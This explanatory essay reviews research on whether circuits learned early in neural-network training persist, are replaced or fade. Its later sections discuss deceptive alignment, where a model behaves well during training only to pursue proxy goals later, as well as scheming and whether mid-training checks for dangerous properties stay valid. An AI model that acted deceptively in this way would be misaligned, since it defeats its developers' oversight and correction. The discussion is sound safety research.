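Detectors for particular word pieces tended to lose influence as detectors for grammatical classes gained it. Among the 100 features with the largest effects, many mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. New ones also kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off by then. Few features mattered at the first and last checkpoints but not at the middle one. One of them, "man", lost nearly all its influence on the task and later regained it.

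In BLOOM, early features were often specific to one language, while later ones were more often shared across several. Bayazit and colleagues describe the early features as merging, but new shared features could also have formed separately and replaced the old ones instead of reusing them.

Features are also limited evidence about circuits, because a crosscoder can show that a model still represents plural nouns even if the weights that detect them have changed completely. Ge and colleagues' own example suggests that circuits can change during training. When a phrase separated the subject from the verb, three different features were the largest contributor to agreement at different times.

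### A stable algorithm in changing heads

Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits directly, mainly on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, along the lines of "Mary and John met, and John handed a book to". The model should answer "Mary". In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
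2. A second group of heads uses this to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

Individual heads changed roles. One became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, or roughly step 14,000. On another task, completing a range of years, the main head that promotes the next item in a sequence lost this behaviour late in training just as another head gained it, and performance stayed stable.

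To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. They blocked those heads' influence on the next step, then divided the effect by the effect of blocking every head that could have contributed. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. These ratios stayed stable after the circuit formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

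This is good evidence that the algorithm persists because it is useful. If it had persisted only because nothing removed it, the original heads should have kept their roles, and other heads would not have replaced them. Parts of an early circuit can therefore disappear while its function continues. Tigges and colleagues point out that the result may not hold for harder tasks, which allow more than one algorithm.

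### Arithmetic without a complete rule

Arithmetic is the closest comparison with the toy networks. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68 in a single step. Llama3-8B combined many rough rules, each implemented by individual neurons, rather than recalling whole answers or carrying out one general procedure.

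One neuron responds to subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or lies in a certain interval. Each neuron favours many wrong answers as well as the right one, but together they give the right answer the highest score. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late layer were enough to account for most of the model's correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognizable rule.

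Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights every 10,000 training steps, starting at step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well. At each checkpoint, they identified the neurons that already followed the same rule as in the finished model. On average, these neurons accounted for 79% of the total contribution from rule neurons at that checkpoint. Deleting the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to a problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint.

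In this period, then, the model added rules and dropped some less important ones, but it did not go through anything like cleanup. The researchers say the less important rules "slowly become vestigial". That may go beyond what they measured, since a neuron that no longer follows its old rule may have taken on another function. The analysis also begins after about 48 billion tokens of training, so the model could have replaced an earlier method by then.

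The pressure that removes lookup tables in modular addition is weaker here because the model never learns a complete rule that would make the partial ones unnecessary. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, and leave open whether regularization would help.

### Separating memorized text by curvature

Language models also memorize long passages word for word. Merullo and colleagues separated this memorization from more general abilities using the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

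The loss on a memorized passage rises steeply if the relevant weights change, but different passages depend on different directions in weight space. If the loss on each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along that passage's own direction and zero along the others, the average curvature along each direction is only 0.1. A direction that serves a general skill, with a curvature of 1 on every passage, averages 1. General mechanisms therefore have higher average curvature than individual memories.

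Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices into components, ranked them by estimated average curvature, and kept the highest-ranked ones until they covered 60% of the total. They did this in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The effects differed widely by task:

| Task | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
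| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model sometimes reasoned correctly and then miscalculated. On one word problem, it wrote the same steps as the original model but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Its accuracy on facts fell most for rare ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most common kinds of fact barely changed.

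Removing the components also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so they were still useful. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The result was different for an image model that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of the images. After they removed low-curvature components from its first and last layers, it gave the memorized wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Memorization had been overriding a working general solution. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

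These experiments extend the evidence for coexistence to a large language model. They provide less evidence about persistence, because the researchers edited fully trained models, and a model can memorize a passage at any point in training.

### How far weight decay shrinks an unused weight

In the modular adder, weight decay alone could shrink an unused weight a hundredfold during cleanup. Language model training uses much weaker decay settings. After *t* steps, the share of an unused weight that remains is about e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the average learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

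The table covers a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, with a weight decay of 0.1, which Han and colleagues give as the usual setting. It shows three illustrative values for the average learning rate, which varies with a model's size and schedule. The last column applies to a circuit whose output depends on the product of two decaying weights.

| Average learning rate | Share of the weight left | Share of the circuit's output left |
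|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 65% | 42% |
| 0.0001 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.0003 | 1.4% | 0.02% |

At the middle rate, decay would take about 460,000 steps to shrink a weight a hundredfold, more than three times the length of the run, so it could weaken an abandoned circuit considerably without deleting it. At the highest rate, it would leave almost nothing. Raising the decay to 1.0, the value that often gave Han and colleagues the best results after fine-tuning, would shrink the weight to less than a millionth of its original size by the end of the run, even at the middle rate.

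These figures assume that the weight receives no gradient after it falls out of use. That is unlikely in a language model, because most weights take part in many predictions. Gradients from those predictions could make a circuit last longer than the table implies, or dismantle it much sooner.

Some early features lose influence much faster than weight decay could explain. Pythia takes about 1,400 steps to go from 1 billion to 4 billion training tokens. With a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by 1.4% in that time at a learning rate of 0.0001, and by 13% at 0.001. Yet the effect of the "man" feature on agreement almost vanished. Gradient updates must have changed the feature or the way later layers used it. Weight decay better fits the slow fading of the features that Ge and colleagues found in the random starting weights, although gradient updates could also produce that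 fading.

### What a leftover would look like

An early component is a leftover if it is still present at the end of training and deleting it doesn't raise the model's overall loss. Testing the model on one task is not enough to establish this. For example, the two attention heads that were hurting a model's performance on one task by step 32,000 may have been helping with others.

Persistent mistakes may be another sign that early learning survives. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tests an OPT language model on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. For some kinds of pair, the model kept preferring the ungrammatical sentence. The paper's hypothesis is that early in training the model behaves approximately like a table of word-pair frequencies, and that it gets stuck with the wrong expectation if those frequencies strongly favor the wrong sentence.

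However, a word pair that is misleading in one sentence may still help the model predict correctly in thousands of others. The model could keep the circuit for that reason and make the same mistakes, much as an image classifier keeps a background shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Researchers cannot tell from the errors alone whether the circuit is still useful or just left over from early training.

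Changing the order of the training data could show whether a language model's mistakes come from early training or from the word-pair statistics of the text. Researchers could train two models on the same text but withhold misleading word pairs from one until the early stage had passed. If both models made the same mistakes, the word-pair statistics would be the likely cause. If only the model that saw the pairs early made them, its early training would have left a lasting effect, and ablation could then show whether an old circuit was responsible.

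## Whether training accumulates layers as evolution does

Evolution tends to add new structure to old structure that stays in place. Some of the reasons old parts persist in evolution also apply to gradient descent, despite the common argument that neural networks will turn out differently because joint optimization can revise everything at once.

### Why evolution keeps old structure

An evolutionary change has to work at once. The philosopher Wimsatt writes in *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error* that selection mostly proceeds by small improvements on the current state, so a new variant has to pass the test "Is it better than what we are now using?" A lineage cannot go a thousand generations with a half-dismantled eye while a better one evolves.

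Old parts also acquire dependents. In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) represent an organism as a network, with arrows from each part or event to the others it affects. A part's generative entrenchment is how much of the organism lies downstream of it. In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part brings an improvement falls exponentially with the number of its dependents. If each dependent has a 90% chance of still working after the change, ten will all work 35% of the time, and fifty only 0.5%. Parts that act early in an embryo's development tend to have the most dependents, so they should change least.

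Wimsatt and Schank tested this by changing one assumption in the biologist Stuart Kauffman's simulations. Kauffman's populations contained 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. Mutations rewired connections at random, and each correct connection lost reduced a network's fitness by the same amount. After 1,000 generations, the networks had lost about 45% of their correct connections, with no pattern to the losses. Wimsatt and Schank made the penalty larger for connections with more genes downstream. Their networks lost about half of the correct connections, but almost all of the lost connections had few genes downstream.

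Evolution does not preserve structure just because it is old. Wimsatt and Schank ask how complex organisms could evolve "in any other than a predominantly accretional way" if their parts become more entrenched as complexity grows. But they also point out that duplicate or redundant parts reduce entrenchment, because the organism no longer relies on a single copy. Some amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins also vary more in early development than the theory suggests, for reasons that are still unclear.

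Selection doesn't preserve a useless part, because nothing else depends on it. But if the part does the organism little harm, selection hardly acts against it either, and only random mutation wears it away. In Kauffman's simulations, each connection had about a 1% chance of mutating per generation, so without selection half of them would have changed within about 70 generations. Kauffman set this rate high to get visible effects quickly, and in nature the remains of disabled genes can last far longer.

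### The same conditions in gradient descent

| Condition | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What a change must do | Leave the organism about as fit as its rivals, or fitter | Follow the local slope of the loss, apart from noise and overshooting |
| What changes at once | A few random mutations | Every weight, each with its own correction |
| What depends on old parts | Later stages of development | Later layers that use the same activations |
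| What removes a useless part | Random mutation, plus selection if the part is costly | Weight decay, plus gradients if the part raises the loss |

The best reason to expect training to differ from evolution is that gradient descent gives every weight its own correction. Suppose that an early part of a network outputs a value *u*, and ten later parts, each serving a different task, multiply *u* by their own weights to get 1. At first, *u* and the ten weights are all 1. Then a new task needs *u* to be 1.25. A single mutation making this change would remove a squared error of 0.0625 on the new task but add the same error to each of the ten old tasks, so it would be selected against. The change works only if the ten weights also fall to 0.8. If a suitable mutation for each weight has a chance of one in 1,000, the chance that all ten arise together is one in 10³⁰. Smaller mutations could make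 the change gradually, but each weight would change only when a suitable mutation affected it. Gradient descent raises *u* a little and lowers all ten weights together as soon as the old outputs rise above 1, and it continues until every error is zero.

The layers of a language model seem to change together during training. Ge and colleagues found that most features in a Pythia model turned nearly perpendicular to their old directions around step 1,000, so the later layers that used them must have changed too.

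Dependents still hold a part in place. Suppose something pushed *u* to 1.25 although no new task required it. Plain gradient descent with small steps would bring *u* back to about 1.15 if it had one dependent, 1.03 if it had ten and 1.003 if it had a hundred, because the pull on *u* is the sum of the pulls from all its dependents. This is a form of generative entrenchment. AdamW should weaken this effect because it sets the step size separately for each weight. If all the weights moved at the same speed, *u* would settle at about 1.13 however many dependents it had.

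Training also moves in small steps. Gradient descent cannot easily take *u* from 1 to −1, because *u* would have to pass through zero, where all the old results vanish whatever the ten weights are. Varma and colleagues' formula describes a similar obstacle, in which a barely formed rule cannot replace a memorized table even though the finished rule would have a lower loss.

A network can sometimes avoid this obstacle by building the replacement alongside the old circuit, much as gene duplication leaves one copy free to change. In Merrill and colleagues' sparse parity networks, the final circuit grew from neurons that had been largely inactive during memorization. But spare capacity can also preserve an old circuit. Chughtai and colleagues' main network kept its early sign circuit, whereas some smaller networks, which had fewer neurons to divide between circuits, lost it.

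Entrenchment in a network depends more on position than age, since a circuit learned early may sit in an upper layer where nothing else relies on it. If entrenchment were the main influence, lower layers should change less than upper ones, but the evidence is mixed. In Gibson and colleagues' transformers, the first layer kept attending to the previous state while the second changed function, whereas in Singh and colleagues' network the first layer changed and the second kept its function. The word-pair subnetworks that Chang and Bergen found fit the prediction better, because they lie largely in the first layer and prepare activations for later ones.

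Weight decay removes useless parts more systematically than mutation does, though it is slow at the settings typical of language models. Gradients act faster, but only on parts that affect the loss on the current data. When training happens in stages, joint optimization adjusts all the weights for the current stage without using data from earlier ones. When Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs without boxes, the circuit that used boxes had nothing to respond to, so its mistakes could not raise the loss. Most of the networks kept the circuit at small and medium learning rates. Of all the settings described so far, this one is the closest to evolution, because the steps are small and the old part does no harm in the new environment.

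Xu calls training Darwinian in an account of circuit survival, but training also differs from evolution in a more basic way. A training run has only one network, so there is no selection among whole networks, and the circuits within it can grow or shrink but do not reproduce.

### Vestiges and early events

In *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra makes the most direct case for studying networks as products of their history. Besides vestigial parts and parts that depend on earlier ones, she describes two historical effects. Traits can compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses visual acuity. Other traits may be side effects, like the DNA that makes up much of a genome but doesn't influence the organism.

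Experiments have found possible counterparts to both. A shortcut that a network learns early can reduce the learning signal for a better feature, and the copying and recall strategies in Singh and colleagues' transformer competed for the same layers. The stray waves in the finished modular adder may be side effects rather than remains of the table.

The essay also suggests that early memorization may be essential for learning to represent the output, even though it is useless later. Modular addition is a counterexample, because a network with enough data can learn the rule without memorizing first.

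In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), a Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra recalls training networks on informal social media text as an undergraduate. A natural plan was to start with more regular text, such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Saphra concluded that giving a network a simple task early on is "poison when you try to scale up", because the network already tends to learn the easy solution and may then just memorize the exceptions. Saphra also says that small early events can "direct a model very strongly in ways that it can't recover from".

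Some evidence supports this, such as the lasting harm from early blur and the single-weight changes that sent runs to different basins. But a different basin does not necessarily mean worse behaviour, and results on the order of training text are mixed.

Saphra is also cautious, telling Quanta Magazine that some early events expected to matter a lot turn out not to. The interview's example of a possible vestige is class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Mildly suppressing these neurons can improve accuracy, but strongly suppressing them from the start of training lowers it, which shows how hard it is to tell in advance what will matter.

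Saphra recommends checking whether a structure and the ability it supposedly provides appear together during training. In one kind of language model, for example, an internal structure formed just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar. Another check is to compare many training runs that differ only at random, because a link between structure and behaviour that appears in all of them is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, *Interpretability Creationism* says that observing training cannot replace experiments, since causal claims require interventions.

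### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Writers on AI risk want to know whether a goal that a model learns early in training could last. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asks how likely training is to produce deceptively aligned models, which behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other goal later.

The answer may depend on path dependence. If it is high, runs can end in very different models depending on what happened along the way. If it is low, similar runs all converge on essentially the same simple solution. For high path dependence, Hubinger argues as follows:

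1. Early in training, a model learns proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand edge, so an agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin.
2. With more varied training, the model improves both its proxies and its knowledge of the world. Each brings diminishing returns, so the proxies are unlikely to become perfect first.
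3. The model eventually understands that it is in training and what the training rewards. It now knows more about the intended goal than its proxies reflect.
4. Gradient descent can improve performance by connecting the model's behaviour to this knowledge. It might build a new circuit that aims at the intended goal, and the old proxies "die out". Or it might turn the proxies into long-term goals, in which case the model does what training rewards in order to protect those goals.
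5. If the proxies become long-term goals, it no longer matters to performance which goals they are, so gradients stop changing them.

Hubinger thinks that turning proxies into long-term goals is the simpler change and therefore the more likely one.

The shortcut experiments support step 1, because networks often learn a crude cue before the feature the task is about. They give less support to the idea in step 4 that proxies disappear once something better exists. Lookup tables mostly disappear under weight decay, but a shortcut that is usually right can stay active alongside the better feature. None of these experiments involves a model that has learned that it is in training, so they do not test steps 3 and 5.

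Hubinger makes an exception to step 5: regularization could still change the goals. Weight decay would not delete them all, as it deletes an unused table, because without any long-term goal the model would lose its reason to behave well and the loss would rise. But the loss would be the same whichever long-term goal the model had. If the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues applies here, weight decay would slowly favour the goal that needed the least weight, which might not be the one the model learned first.

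If path dependence is low, Hubinger compares possible finished models by how simple and how fast they are, so the argument does not rely on early goals surviving. The models all need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ mainly in their goals. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal, so it may take less information to specify than a model with the complicated goal its developers intended. But it is slower, because it has to work out each time that behaving well serves its own goal.

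At the time of the talk, Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence, partly because networks that grok seem to reach the exact algorithm whatever they did beforehand. Later work makes grokking weaker evidence for this. Networks that grok find the same kind of rule but differ in its details, and a network that already has the rule can keep it with less data than a new network needs to find it. Juneja and colleagues' BERT models trained on the same data but settled on different strategies, which is evidence for high path dependence.

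The philosopher Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* that arguments about the path training takes may not matter if gradient descent in effect compares kinds of model directly. Grokking comes close to this when weight decay shifts a network from a circuit that needs large weights to one that needs smaller weights. But a local minimum can prevent the shift, so gradient descent does not always make the comparison.

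### Whether a check halfway through training still holds at the end

Developers might want to examine a model for dangerous properties while it is still simple enough to understand. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) discusses when this would work. If early circuits survive, a property found halfway through training is likely to be there at the end. But a later circuit could replace large parts of the earlier ones because it handles more cases per weight. Hebbar and Hubinger say this would be "devastating" for the kind of path dependence that makes early checks useful.

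They treat the survival of circuits as one of several aspects of path dependence, alongside variation between runs and sensitivity to early interventions. They expect these aspects to occur together but acknowledge they have no proof. In the experiments so far, the aspects often have not occurred together. Speck and Shepard's language models stayed in the basin they had entered early but lost what they had learned about a particular passage. In the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, an algorithm lasted while the heads that carried it out changed, so a check made midway through training could have stayed accurate about what the model computes after becoming outdated about which heads compute it.

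A commenter on the post objected to asking whether machine learning as a whole has high or low path dependence, since some training processes probably have much more of it than others. Someone agreed in a reply and added that developers could adjust path dependence. The evidence supports this view, since Kwok and colleagues made networks less sensitive to small early changes by adjusting the training settings.

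### Shard theory

Shard theory also concerns early values, but it adds a way for them to influence later training. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), says that training strengthens whatever computations were active shortly before a reward. For example, a baby who happens to get a lollipop shaped like a red disc into its mouth becomes more likely to reach for red discs. Over time, such computations link up into larger circuits, called shards, which steer behaviour in the situations that activate them. Because rewards come from many overlapping tasks, the learner acquires many shards, each steering it towards something that has tended to accompany reward.

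A learner of this kind also influences its own training, since its actions help determine which rewards it receives. Udell gives the example of someone who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical there. In shard theory's terms, the person's other values prevent experiences that would strengthen the egotistical one. Early values can persist this way even if gradient descent could easily change them.

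Most experiments on superseded circuits do not test this mechanism because they use supervised learning, in which a network's answers do not affect the examples it sees next. Nikishin and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are more relevant because the agents collected their own data. But when Nikishin and colleagues examined an agent that had failed, they found the damage in its weights, not in the data it had collected. This does not rule out shard theory's mechanism in an agent that can foresee how an experience would change it.

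In a 2022 summary of shard theory, Lawrence Chan (posting as LawrenceC) objected that as training covers more kinds of task, fewer proxies match the reward in all of them, so training should select against agents that pursue imperfect proxies. Alex Turner, a leading proponent of the theory, replied that gradient descent updates an agent only on what the agent has actually done. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, might be able to earn a million points through a glitch by taking 300 precise actions in a row. If it chose each correct action half the time, it would find the whole sequence about once in 10⁹⁰ attempts, so in practice training would never reinforce it.

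Both arguments seem partly right. More varied training weakens misleading cues, as counterexamples do in image classifiers, but it can correct behaviour only in situations the agent reaches. Udell describes shard theory as a research program whose work is still to be done, and thinks it will probably not succeed.

### From circuits to goals

Studies of circuits that add numbers or label images did not examine goals, which may be harder to isolate. A table of sums has a clear function, and researchers can delete it and count the errors. A goal would affect choices in many different situations, perhaps through many circuits, and two different goals could produce the same behaviour throughout training. Researchers may not find a separate circuit for a goal. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* (2025) reports an attempt to locate and redirect the goals of a small agent in an open-ended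 game. It found no goal-directed reasoning that could be redirected, only reflexes tied to particular goals, some of which could be partly redirected. The experiment did not test whether early goals persist.

The four possible fates of a superseded circuit would affect a system's coherence (how well its choices fit a single set of aims) in different ways. An agent might first learn to approach coins and later learn to do what its user asks. If training removes the early circuit, it cannot conflict with the later one, although it may have influenced how the agent learned to interpret its user's requests.

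If training reuses parts of the early circuit, there need not be a conflict either. The same coin detector can serve an agent that always approaches coins and one that collects them only on request. But a fault in the detector would then affect the new behaviour, and deleting the detector to remove the old tendency would also damage the new behaviour.

A circuit causes no conflict while it is silenced. But later training could restore it, perhaps just by raising a few weights, as in the networks where BatchNorm had suppressed memorizing neurons. The agent would then approach coins again without relearning the behaviour.

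Only a retained circuit still influences the agent's choices, and it need not cause trouble. The sign circuit of Chughtai and colleagues always agreed with the complete rule. Circuits that disagree can also produce orderly behaviour if one reliably overrides the other, or if each handles different cases. In shard theory, an agent whose shards bargain well acts almost as if it had a single set of preferences, but bad bargaining can produce someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars.

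An early circuit that persists and sometimes favors a different answer from the general solution may change the network's output only in unusual cases. In the bird-and-background example, weight decay that held the bird feature at a strength of 5 left the background feature at about 1.2. When the bird is clearly visible, the network answers correctly whatever the background. When the bird is mostly hidden and provides only a fifth of its usual signal, it contributes 1, so a misleading background determines the answer. Similarly, an agent that kept its early tendency to move toward coins might follow every clear request and head for the coins only when a request was vague.
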